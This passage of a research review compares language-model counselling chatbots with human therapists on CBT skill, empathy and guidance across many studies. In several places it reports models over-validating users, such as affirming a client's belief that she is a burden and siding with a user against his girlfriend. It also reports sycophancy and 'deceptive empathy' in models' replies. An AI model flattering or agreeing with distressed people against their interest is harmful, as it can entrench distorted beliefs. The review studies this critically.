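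The study defines a distortion as mild if the person can question the thought with minimal guidance, and severe if they cannot question it at all. So the models did the least cognitive work for the people who most needed someone else to start it. Human counsellors may also find severe distortions harder, but Zhong and colleagues did not have any rated for comparison.

### Full CBT sessions compared with human therapists

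Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) provide a human comparison in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. They gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of CBT with a chatbot. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the participants were university students with problems such as presentation anxiety, occasional worrying and perfectionism, and that their sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages.

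A second language model ran in the background of each conversation, tracking the time and prompting the chatbot to move from building rapport to understanding the problem, then to an intervention, and finally to a polite close. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. For a benchmark, the researchers combined the results of 18 earlier studies that had used the same scale on human therapists.

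The chatbot reached the usual pass mark of 40 out of 66 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists. Herbener and colleagues express this difference as d = −0.30, or about three-tenths of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically significant. Against the six high-quality human studies, the difference was close to zero (d = −0.08) and not significant. Against five medium-quality studies, the chatbot did better (d = 0.52). Most of the human advantage must therefore come from the remaining studies, which were presumably the weakest.

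According to Dolan, the chatbot scored above human therapists on the half of the scale covering general skills, such as expressing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but below them on the half covering CBT-specific skills. It had trouble identifying a student's key beliefs, guiding the student towards their own discoveries, and adapting a technique to the person.

The comparison by Herbener and colleagues is better evidence of a real gap than the Zhong ratings. Human therapists also tend to score higher on warmth than on technique, so the same pattern in a chatbot might only mean that technique is harder. Herbener and colleagues compared the chatbot with people on each half of the scale separately. If the CBT items were just harder for everyone, the chatbot should not have scored below the humans on that half while scoring above them on the other.

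The comparison is still indirect, since the human scores come from other researchers' studies, with different raters and different clients. Many of those therapists may have been treating people with more serious problems, which would make the chatbot look better by comparison. The graduate students also knew they were scoring an AI and had only text to judge.

The short session could also have lowered the CBT-specific scores in particular, because a chatbot can show understanding within a few messages but takes longer to find a belief, test it and agree on homework. The community sessions described earlier averaged 431 turns.

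Herbener told Dolan that the team was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions. Herbener also suggested that a fuller assessment of chatbots may need entirely new methods that account for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that goes against the evidence or the user's interest. People who rate therapists have had little reason to look for sycophancy, and a chatbot that affirms everything could earn marks for warmth.

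In another study, reported by Psychiatric News (2025), Acevedo and colleagues had a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each spend 45 minutes on the same scenario with a person playing a patient. The psychiatrist used only text chat, so the transcripts looked alike. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Scale without knowing that AI was involved, and the psychiatrist did better in most areas. The result adds only a little to the case because the study used one transcript from each side and a model that is now several generations old.

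### Over-validation and "deceptive empathy"

Practitioners who read chatbot transcripts describe the problem in more detail than the scores provide. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) draws on 137 sessions. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote CBT instructions for several models, tested them on themselves in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. The researchers simulated the other 27 sessions by giving a model parts of real counselling conversations and having it write the next reply. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed these simulated sessions.

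In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The model repeated this back to her as a very significant pain and added, "that's quite a heavy burden for you to bear yourself". All three psychologists thought the model had made things worse by supporting the belief instead of challenging it. One thought that the client was out of touch with reality and that the model had "leaned into" it.

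The model did call it a "feeling" that her father "might" wish this, which is more careful than agreeing that he does. A good therapist might begin similarly and then ask what her father had said or done. The rest of the conversation came from a real session with a human counsellor, so the model had little chance to build towards a question over several turns. The psychologists could fairly criticise the reply for not challenging the belief, but they could not know whether the model would have challenged it later.

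Iftikhar and colleagues also object to what they call "deceptive empathy", the use of phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" by a system that has no self to hear or understand. One peer counsellor said that a successful therapist uses such words to stay with a person's feelings, but "When AI does that, it feels wrong." This objection is separate from the clinical one. It would still apply to a chatbot that said "I understand" and then asked an excellent Socratic question, which would satisfy someone worried only about missing cognitive work.

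But the two complaints are connected. The researchers argue that false empathy can make a chatbot seem like both a friend and an authority on the person's mental health. A person who sees it that way is likely to give its agreement more weight, including when it agrees with a distorted belief.

The study cannot show how often any of this happens, because Iftikhar and colleagues identified 15 kinds of failure but did not count how often each occurred. They also did not look for the same failures in human counsellors. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, all of them old by now, and the practitioners worked with a single support platform.

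### Advice in place of questions

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) counted what chatbots and therapists do in their replies. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, they wrote two scripts of five or six messages each. In one, a person is caught between a partner and disapproving parents, and in the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots replied to the same messages, and two raters classified what each reply did.

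| What the reply did | Therapists, average | Chatbots, average |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Pointed out something positive about the person | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |

All these differences except the one for sympathy are statistically significant. The chatbots wrote about 3.6 times as many words as the therapists, which may partly explain why they made more suggestions. But they asked for detail only half as often, even though the extra length gave them more room for questions.

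The therapists then read conversations from three of the chatbots (ChatGPT, Pi and Replika) and commented as they went. They liked much of what they read, especially the validation and the way the chatbots reflected feelings back. Their main complaint was that the chatbots gave advice before gathering enough information. Most of the therapists thought of therapy as "inquiry rather than advice", and one compared Replika's directive style to that of an intern who is still learning.

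In the relationship scenario, Pi called the girlfriend's anger and threats unfortunate and told the user, "you deserve to be with someone who respects and supports you". A therapist called this risky and possibly unfair to the girlfriend, since the chatbot had heard only one side and asked very little. Another therapist pointed out that the chatbot did not know whether the couple had met last week or three years ago. This is the same mistake as in the first reply to the employee, where sympathy for a person turned into agreement with their account of other people.

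A counsellor can ask many questions without going near the distorted belief, so asking for detail is not in itself cognitive work. But a counsellor who doesn't ask what happened has no evidence to test the belief against. The fixed scripts are a limitation, because the person's next message stayed the same whatever the therapists or chatbots asked, so neither could show how they would have used an answer. The chatbots were also May 2024 versions of general-purpose or companion products, and none was designed specifically for therapy.

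These findings change the critics' argument somewhat, because the chatbots comforted people and then told them what to do. Several practitioners in the Iftikhar study noticed the same pattern when they compared sessions to lectures. A person who receives a kind message followed by five practical tips may well think the chatbot has done the clinical work.

### CBT by rote

One earlier study found almost the reverse of what the critics describe. In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) asked psychologists to compare language models with human peer counsellors. The humans were better at the relational side of counselling. According to Scholich and colleagues' summary, the peer counsellors drifted away from CBT, while the models kept more closely to it.

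Part of the explanation is that peer counsellors have much less training than therapists, so they set a lower standard for CBT technique. But a chatbot can also follow CBT closely and do it badly. In the later Iftikhar study, practitioners saw models repeatedly classify completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, which the researchers describe as "high treatment fidelity but low clinical flexibility". A rater who checks only whether the counsellor named a distortion would credit such a session, although the client would have learned little about their own thought.

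Herbener made a similar distinction, saying that chatbots show promise in following the CBT protocol but may struggle to adapt it to different people. A reply that lacks the cognitive work can therefore look like comfort, advice or textbook CBT, depending on the model and its instructions.

### Ruptures in newer models

Most of these studies used models that are now out of date. Lee and colleagues tested three from 2026: ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 Extended Thinking and Gemini 3 Thinking. They studied ruptures, moments when the relationship between a client and a therapist is strained. A client may withdraw into one-word answers or complain that an exercise is pointless. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, each containing at least one rupture, and recruited 22 mental health experts, including trainees.

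All three models assigned every rupture to the right one of six broad categories, and they identified the exact type in 90% to 100% of the conversations. The experts matched the reference labels only 73% of the time for the broad category and 56% for the exact type. The models' higher scores don't necessarily mean that they understood the clients better. All seven experts who saw one conversation chose the same label, which differed from the reference label, so the reference label may have been wrong or the case ambiguous. The experts also drew on the whole conversation and often said they were unsure, whereas the models tended to pick out a phrase and match it to a category.

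Each model then chose one of ten repair strategies from a clinical manual and wrote the chatbot's next message. The experts rated these messages as only moderately effective and criticised their timing, depth and fit with the context. ChatGPT relied heavily on validation, choosing in 10 of the 21 conversations to tell the client that their defensiveness was understandable. The experts also used validation a lot, but they combined it with open questions and other steps as the conversation developed. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 conversations, which can mean moving on before the client has had a chance to explain what was wrong.

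The design may have made the models look somewhat narrower than they are, because they had to choose one strategy while the experts could describe several. The experts also rated only replies written by models, so there is no human score to compare with "moderately effective". The study also looked at ruptures, which are problems in the relationship rather than errors in the client's reasoning. It still gives critics their most up-to-date evidence, because it shows that recent models recognised a clinical problem almost perfectly but gave responses that experts found shallow.

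### Whether anyone notices

The claim that warmth keeps people from noticing missing clinical work rests mainly on what practitioners expect. One peer counsellor in the Iftikhar study could correct the model when it went wrong, but attributed this to knowing enough about counselling. People who have never had good therapy may not realise that a chatbot has failed to ask a question a good therapist would ask, and so be unable to correct it. Iftikhar and colleagues call this an anticipated risk and did not test it on untrained users.

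Professionals can tell warmth from clinical work, at least when they have time to study a transcript. The therapists in the Scholich study praised the chatbots' validation and criticised the lack of questions in the same conversations. However, they were not in distress, and the replies were not meant to comfort them.

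## The case that the replies are clinically good enough

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, clinicians rated language models' replies about as highly as those of human professionals for overall quality, and sometimes much higher. If warmth hides poor clinical work, clinicians who don't know who wrote the replies should rate them high for empathy but low for quality. Defenders of language-model counselling can conclude that the replies are already good enough, at least for short written exchanges. They can also argue that warmth is a large part of what makes therapy work, so a warm reply achieves more than critics think.

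### Replies to patients in an online CBT programme

In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on online CBT for functional somatic disorder. People with this disorder have lasting, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. In this kind of programme, patients work through exercises on a website and exchange messages with a therapist. Three of the researchers wrote messages from fictitious patients, including typing errors. Four psychologists who had worked on a real programme like this wrote replies, taking a median of 18 minutes over each. Llama answered the same messages, and the researchers used its first answer every time.

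They then showed 54 psychologists and doctors five of the messages, each with one human reply and one from the model. The clinicians had experience of the disorder or of online CBT, and the researchers did not tell them who had written which reply.

| What clinicians rated, from 1 to 5 | Model | Human therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the response | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| How helpful it would be for the patient | 3.85 | 3.93 |
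| "The response is empathetic" | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| "The response is professional" | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Whether the information fits the treatment protocol | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Only the difference in empathy is statistically significant, and Lamm and colleagues consider even that too small to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall quality runs from −0.13 to 0.21, so a large gap in either direction is unlikely for these replies. This is a good result for the model, because it was already dated and was compared with specialists in the treatment.

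However, the interval reflects differences between raters, not the choice of messages. With five messages, one reply that scored a point lower would reduce its side's average by 0.2, nearly as much as the largest difference in the table. The model also wrote in English, while the psychologists wrote in Danish and their replies may have lost some polish in translation.

### What the same clinicians wrote in their comments

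Thirty of the 54 clinicians also left written comments, 166 in all. They tended to describe the model's replies as well written and structured, with useful advice, but also as generic, impersonal and detached from the patient's message. Some found the empathy excessive. They thought some of the advice did not challenge the patient enough and might encourage the patient to keep avoiding things. They found the human replies less tidy but often praised them for balancing empathy with direction and challenge, and for suggesting concrete changes.

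These comments are close to what the critics say, yet the ratings barely differ, partly because most of the five ratings could not have reflected the complaint. A clinician who finds a reply too sympathetic will still strongly agree that it is empathetic. A generic reply that repeats the programme's advice correctly deserves full marks for following the protocol, and it may also be professional.

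None of the five ratings measured whether a reply identified a distorted thought. Suppose a patient writes that their heart raced on a walk, that walking must therefore be damaging it, and that they have stopped going out. A reply could sympathise, explain correctly how to build up activity, and do well on all five ratings without asking why the patient thinks a racing heart means damage.

Clinicians who thought the lack of challenge was serious could still have lowered their ratings for overall quality and helpfulness. The humans scored higher only on helpfulness, and by just 0.08, which could easily be chance. Lamm and colleagues suggest that single ratings may be too coarse to pick up specific faults. They also point out that people may be more likely to comment when they have a reservation, in which case the complaint was less common than the comments suggest.

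Both explanations are plausible, and when quality gets a single rating, good writing can also make up for a failure to challenge the patient enough. The ratings are therefore decent evidence that the model's replies were about as good overall as the therapists', but weak evidence that they challenged patients as well.

How much this matters depends on how people use the model. Lamm and colleagues have in mind a tool that drafts replies for a therapist to check and edit. The therapist can add a missing question, though they warn that therapists may come to accept drafts without enough thought. Someone who writes to a chatbot at home has no therapist to add the question.

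### Answers to questions from the public

The models did even better in *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 questions from CounselChat, a public website where licensed therapists answer anonymous questions about subjects such as depression, divorce and anger. For each question, the researchers collected the most popular therapist answer and one answer from each of three models, all no longer than 250 words. They recruited 100 mental health professionals and had five of them rate each answer without knowing its source, for a total of 2,000 evaluations.

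| Source of the answer | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

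All three models beat the therapists on overall quality, even though about a third of GPT-4's answers were refusals that referred the person to a professional.

The table also contains some of the best evidence that clinicians judge quality by more than warmth. Gemini's answers were about as warm as the therapists' (2.76 against 2.72, a difference well within chance), but the experts rated them 0.66 points higher overall. GPT-4 was clearly warmer than Gemini, yet their overall scores were nearly the same. If the overall ratings had depended only on warmth, Gemini should have scored about the same as the therapists and lower than GPT-4.

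It is less clear what else the experts were rewarding. Neither GPT-4 nor Gemini was significantly more specific than the therapists, but both did much better on factual consistency and toxicity, which includes dismissive and stigmatising language. Li and colleagues found that the experts' most common reasons for giving therapists' answers low marks were unfounded generalisations or assumptions (46.7%) and an unsuitable tone, such as a dismissive one (36.1%). The models therefore seem to have been rated higher partly because they avoided errors and rudeness, which is a clinical advantage but a different one from identifying distorted thoughts.

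None of the six measures assessed whether a reply identified a distortion. Factual consistency comes closest, because an expert could mark down a reply that told the employee with the harsh manager that colleagues looked down on them. But a reply that only sympathised would contain nothing incorrect. Specificity measures how well a reply addresses the person's question, so if the employee had asked how to resign politely, a good resignation letter would have scored very well.

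### Safety flags and clinical technique

The experts flagged answers that contained medical advice only a licensed professional should give. They flagged the therapists' answers most often, at 17%. Li and colleagues treat the flags as an important safety concern about the models, particularly Llama 3.3, but the flags do not show that the models were less safe than the therapists. The experts also often disagreed about what to flag. Of the 188 sentences in Llama 3.3's answers that at least one expert marked as medical advice, only 18 were marked by two or more.

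The experts flagged some replies over medication and others for suggesting CBT or mindfulness, which they thought needed tailoring and oversight. A model that offered a CBT technique could therefore lose marks for safety and gain none for clinical skill. This makes the flags a poor guide to cognitive work, although the experts probably wouldn't have flagged a simple question about the evidence for a belief.

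Ten of the experts then wrote 120 questions meant to provoke six failures, and five other professionals checked the answers of nine models. GPT-5, the newest of the nine, had the highest rates of suggesting specific therapy techniques (85%) and specific medication (47%) when the questions were designed to provoke those failures. It also had the lowest rate of unsupported assumptions, at 15%, compared with 40% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fewer assumptions should mean fewer replies like the first one to the employee, which treated a guess about colleagues as fact. But each failure had only 20 questions, so the rates are rough.

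### The human side of the comparison

The therapists on CounselChat wrote short, informal answers to strangers and could not ask questions first. Beating them does not show that a model can match what the same therapists do with their own clients. This comparison may still be the relevant one for someone whose only alternative is a public forum, and there are many such people. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 70% of people with mental illness lack adequate care.

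Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, used the same website and asked 23 licensed therapists directly whether each answer was "acceptable from a professional perspective". The therapists also rated clarity, support, respect and similar qualities. They rated the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama above those from the website's therapists on every item. The models had no word limit and wrote much longer answers. The researchers had also checked every answer for harmful content before showing it to anyone, so the result provides little evidence about how often a model gives a dangerous reply.

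The evidence for these differences is weaker than it appears. Wang and colleagues report significance tests but not the size of the therapists' preference, and only 3 of the 18 comparisons remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. A professional could also find an answer acceptable because it contains nothing objectionable, and no item measured whether the answer identified a distortion.

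The same therapists were reluctant to recommend language models. About a quarter would recommend them for general information, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend them for the sort of advice given in a therapy session. The therapists had just preferred the models' answers without knowing it, so their reluctance could be prejudice, but a therapist can also reasonably like a model's written answer and doubt that the model could conduct treatment.

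Franke Föyen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with stronger human competition, the psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists who write a mental health advice column for the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. GPT-4 had 20 earlier columns to draw on and answered six other letters from readers. Forty-three licensed clinicians rated the advice from both. GPT-4 averaged 3.46 out of 5 for scientific quality and the columnists 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored significantly higher on two of three kinds of empathy.

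One columnist wrote roughly two-thirds of the human answers in the test, so the result depends heavily on that person's work. "Scientific quality" was a single rating of how sound the advice was, and no item rated whether a reply identified a distortion. One of the empathy ratings is misleadingly named "cognitive empathy", which here means understanding and acknowledging another person's perspective. A reply can do that without helping the person test that perspective.

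The clinicians correctly guessed whether advice came from GPT-4 or an expert only 45% of the time. But they rated its scientific quality at an average of 3.75 when they thought an expert had written it, and 2.93 when they thought AI had. Franke Föyen and colleagues see this as a bias in favour of human experts, but clinicians may also have guessed "AI" because they found the advice poor.

Clinicians in the online CBT study correctly identified 63% of the model's replies, so some of them may have marked those replies down for coming from a machine. If that was bias, the study's case for the models is stronger.

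### Naming a patient's thoughts when asked

*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) came closest of these comparisons to measuring whether a therapist or model recognises a patient's thought. It tested skill in behavioural activation, a form of CBT that treats depression by helping people return to rewarding activities. Eight trainee psychotherapists and six models worked through ten scenes from therapy, such as a patient crying after failing to finish a difficult task. They first said what the patient was probably feeling and thinking, and why, then planned the next step and wrote a reply. Two licensed psychotherapists scored all the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

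In the first test, the models averaged 4.54 for anticipating the patient's thoughts and the trainees averaged 3.53, with every model scoring higher than every trainee. The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study the materials, while the models received the same materials in their instructions. In the second test, the trainees' average rose to 4.01 and the models' fell to 4.43, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The models scored significantly higher in that test on following the therapy's principles and techniques (3.96 against 3.54) and on empathy (4.35 against 3.64). They had also scored higher on both in the first test, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

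These results are some evidence that models can grasp what a distressed person is thinking. But the psychotherapists scored how well the predicted thoughts fitted the patient, not whether anyone spotted an error in them. A participant could correctly predict that the patient was thinking "I'm a failure" without recognising the thought as labeling or addressing it in the reply.

The test also had everyone write down the patient's thoughts before composing a reply. The models had these notes available when they wrote to the patient, which may have given them a useful plan. People don't normally ask a chatbot to do this before it replies.

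The comparison favoured the models in other ways. The trainees wrote by hand, which may have led to shorter answers, and in the second test they worked from memory while the models were given the materials. Access to the materials cannot explain the models' lead in the first test, when neither side had them. Most of the trainees were in their second year, so the study does not show how the models compare with experienced therapists.

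Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, evaluated whole sessions instead of single replies. They gave GPT-4o detailed instructions for a seven-phase session and had it talk to 48 simulated clients, each a language model playing a depressed young person. Ten therapists and advanced trainees scored the transcripts on a 14-item scale for behavioural activation. The average was 4.03 out of 6, and 13 of the 14 items passed 3, the mark for satisfactory work. Planning activities scored 4.98, higher than the separate ratings for empathy (4.81) and rapport (4.12). Raters used different items for each of these, so the gaps may mean little, but the chatbot clearly did more than offer comfort.

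The therapists mainly criticised the chatbot for insufficient clinical reasoning. In one session it accepted an evening nap as a suitable activity without asking whether it would help. In another, the simulated client repeatedly asked "What if that doesn't help?" and the chatbot kept answering until the session lost its structure. A therapist might have treated that question as a sign of a hopeless belief and explored it. The scale measures behavioural activation, which mainly aims to change what people do, so even a high score would not show that the chatbot could identify a distortion.

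The study had no human-led sessions for comparison, and the simulated clients were easy to treat. The therapists rated the clients' difficulty at 1.23 out of 6 on average and noted that the clients went along with most suggestions. Real patients often can't think of any activity they would enjoy, so the chatbot would probably score lower with them.

### A trial using the Cognitive Therapy Scale

Blind ratings on a scale that includes cognitive work would be stronger evidence. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised, double-blind trial in which AI counsellors made by the company Limbic scored higher than licensed CBT therapists on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. These counsellors combine a general-purpose model with a separate system for clinical reasoning.

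This is the most direct challenge to the critics, because raters using the scale must judge how well the counsellor finds and works on important thoughts. But the same trial also partly supports the critics. Limbic reports that its counsellors outperformed the same models without the reasoning system, scoring 43% higher than any general-purpose model on its own. Rollwage and colleagues warn that such models can miss emotional cues and reinforce harmful beliefs. Limbic sells the reasoning system, so it has a commercial interest in both results. A higher total score would not prove better cognitive work, because it could come from the scale's general items.

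Herbener and colleagues' comparison of chatbot sessions with earlier studies of human therapists is more relevant to chatbots without such an addition. The total scores were nearly equal, but the chatbots scored lower on CBT technique.

### Warmth as part of the treatment

The other argument for warm replies rests on the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Napiwotzki and colleagues call the alliance a critical factor in reducing symptoms, and Li and colleagues cite research linking empathy to the alliance and the alliance to good results. If much of the benefit of therapy comes through the alliance, and empathy helps build it, then an empathetic reply is already part of the treatment, regardless of how well the model does cognitive work.

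Defenders of the replies could argue that critics mistake one part of CBT for the whole of therapy. They could accept that a purely sympathetic reply does nothing to challenge distorted thinking and still say that challenging it may not be what matters most. Someone who has never told anyone about their depression might gain a great deal from an understanding reply, and might then feel able to question their own thoughts or talk to a friend. Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning in designing their ratings. They chose qualities such as support and respect because research links them to the therapeutic alliance and to how helpful people find a conversation.

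The argument's step from empathy to alliance is weak. A kind tone may create a bond, but agreeing on goals and tasks takes some back-and-forth, and most of these studies tested single replies. Lamm and colleagues also point out that people may value empathy less when they know a machine produced it, and the clinicians who gave the high empathy ratings usually didn't know.

The evidence about the alliance also comes largely from human therapists, in whom Goldberg and colleagues found that warmth and technique tend to go together. Some of the benefit attributed to a therapist's warmth may therefore come from their technique. A chatbot can offer warmth without technique, so its users may not get the same benefit. Researchers have not yet settled how much warmth and technique each contribute.

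Even if the therapeutic alliance accounts for most of the benefit of counselling, the argument only justifies replies that leave a distorted belief alone, not those that strengthen it. Both replies to the employee with the harsh manager were sympathetic, but one confirmed the employee's belief about the office, while the other asked what the manager actually said. Someone who thinks warmth matters most still has a reason to prefer the reply that asked, unless the question would make the employee feel less understood.

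## The case that the gap depends on the model and the scale

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 3.97 out of 5 for empathy in the Zhong study but only 2.09 for Bias Guidance, which measures how well a counsellor helps someone correct a distorted thought. When other researchers rated the same model with a different rubric, it scored 4.05 for empathy and 4.24 for guidance. Results like these support a third view, that some models score high on empathy and low on competence on some scales, but that this is not a general property of language models.

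### Strong guidance and uneven empathy

Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) reported the second pair of scores in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, a separate study from the one on cognitive atrophy. They gave nine models 500 messages from people seeking help and told each model to answer as a supportive, informative licensed psychiatrist who offers clear guidance. Two co-authors with psychiatric training scored the 4,500 replies without knowing which model wrote them. Three of the models also appear in the Zhong study.

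| Model | Empathy, Zhong and colleagues | Bias Guidance, Zhong and colleagues | Empathy, Badawi and colleagues | Guidance, Badawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.97 | 2.09 | 4.05 | 4.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.69 | 1.71 | 4.12 | 3.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.11 | 2.52 | 3.86 | 3.83 |

The gap of 1.6 to 2 points in the Zhong study almost disappears in the Badawi study. This seems to be mainly because the two teams defined "guidance" differently. Badawi and colleagues looked for clear, actionable and clinically sound advice, while Zhong and colleagues gave generic advice a 3 and reserved a 5 for Socratic questions. A reply with five sensible tips for coping with a harsh manager could therefore get full marks for guidance from Badawi's team but middling marks from Zhong's. Badawi and colleagues rated six qualities, none of which covers whether the reply identified a distorted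 thought.

The rubric may not explain the whole change, because the studies differ in other ways too. Zhong and colleagues used Chinese counselling conversations and reported a limit of 128 tokens per reply, while Badawi and colleagues rated single replies of up to 512 tokens.

Badawi and colleagues conclude that models have a "cognitive-affective gap", giving reliable information but unreliable empathy. The paper's average scores support this only weakly. Safety (4.89) and interpretation (4.85) scored highest, followed by informativeness (4.11), helpfulness (4.06), empathy (4.03) and guidance (3.80). The paper defines guidance, informativeness and safety as cognitive and the other three as affective. By that definition, the affective scores average 4.31 and the cognitive scores 4.27. The gap appears only if interpretation is counted as cognitive, as it is in the paper's discussion of the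 results. Empathy scores also varied no more than guidance scores, with standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.87.

All four commercial models got low marks (3 or less) more often for empathy than for guidance. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, got low marks for empathy in 28% of its replies and for guidance in 11%. All five open models got low marks more often for guidance. One of the DeepSeek models did so in 52% of its replies, compared with 22% for empathy. The open models were all small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

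Average guidance scores ranged from 2.46 to 4.43 across the nine models, while empathy scores ranged only from 3.64 to 4.38. Weak models apparently manage a kind tone much more easily than useful advice. If so, researchers who test small models will tend to find warmth ahead of competence, and the gap may shrink or reverse in stronger ones. But the guidance scores measure advice, and a model that gives better advice may still never question a distorted belief.

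### Role-played CBT sessions

Results differ again on a scale designed for CBT. For *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) transcribed 17 role-played sessions that licensed professionals had posted on YouTube. They gave five models the conversation so far and asked for the therapist's next line. GPT-4o then scored the models and the therapists from 0 to 6 on six items from the Cognitive Therapy Scale.

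| Item | Therapists | Five models, average | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.88 | 3.01 | 3.53 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.35 | 3.39 | 3.76 |
| Collaboration | 3.18 | 2.31 | 2.82 |
| Guided discovery | 3.41 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Focus | 3.53 | 2.52 | 3.06 |
| Strategy | 3.29 | 2.24 | 2.71 |

The models trailed the therapists by about a point on focus and strategy, as critics would expect, but by almost as much on interpersonal effectiveness, the item closest to warmth. The gap was smallest on guided discovery, which is central to cognitive work, and two of the models (Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B) scored higher than the therapists on it.

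The models' lead on guided discovery may come partly from the scoring. The models wrote longer lines than the therapists, often ending in an open question, and a language model judging the text could easily mistake that for skill. One therapist said "It's difficult to get through", which may have worked well when spoken but looks weak in a transcript. Bedi and colleagues also read the replies and found that several models tended to agree with clients instead of exploring what they said. GPT-4o-mini told one client, "Absolutely, your feelings and decisions should be what matter most".

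Bedi and colleagues also tried giving the models passages from CBT tutorials, and most scores fell. The models given passages saw only the last three turns of the conversation, whereas the others saw the whole session, so the missing context may have caused the drop.

### Three kinds of empathy

Bedi and colleagues scored empathy separately, using an automated method that rates each of three parts from 0 to 2. Reactions express warmth or compassion ("I'm sorry you're going through this"), explorations are questions about the person's feelings, and interpretations show that the counsellor understands them.

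| | Reactions | Explorations | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.09 | 1.53 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | 1.92 | 0.01 |

Qwen 7B expressed about three times as much warmth as the therapists but asked about feelings less than half as much. GPT-4o-mini asked about feelings twice as much as the therapists did. A researcher could use this table to argue that language models are either more or less empathetic than therapists, depending on which column they use to measure empathy.

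Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models have limited empathy, largely because their scores for interpretations were near zero. But the therapists averaged only 0.19 out of 2, so the method found little interpretation in their replies either. It may also miss some. GPT-4o-mini, using the tutorials, averaged 0.00 even though it told a student that it "makes sense that preparing for exams could create a lot of stress", which most people would read as understanding.

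Asking about feelings is also different from helping someone examine a belief. Llama 3 8B with the tutorials had the highest exploration score (1.96) and the lowest guided discovery score (1.88). If a counsellor keeps asking the employee with the harsh manager how the comment made them feel, the counsellor will look attentive but won't find out what the manager said.

### Warm replies, cold sessions

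The psychologists in *Therapy as an NLP Task* described GPT-4's sessions as "cold and formulaic", although models usually do well on empathy when people rate single replies. The psychologists read 27 sessions by human peer counsellors and 27 in which GPT-4 answered the same clients' messages, without being told which were which.

A test that rates single replies would give little credit for much of the peer counsellors' empathy. When one client said that a training programme would take three years longer than expected, the counsellor wrote, "Oh wow... 3 years??" The client then explained that these were on top of four years already planned. GPT-4 did not follow up, so that detail never came out. In another session, a client with panic attacks mentioned having a child. The counsellor asked whether this was recent and learned that the client had just become a father and felt new cultural expectations.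 GPT-4 did not ask about the child.

GPT-4 kept more closely to CBT procedure than the peer counsellors, one of whom paused a session to feed a neighbour's dog. But the psychologists also saw GPT-4 focus on superficial thoughts, lecture, and impose solutions, whereas the peer counsellors asked skilful questions that helped clients reach their own conclusions. Raters would therefore prefer GPT-4 if they checked for adherence to CBT procedure, but the peers if they looked for guided discovery. GPT-4's sessions were less effective overall, according to the study.

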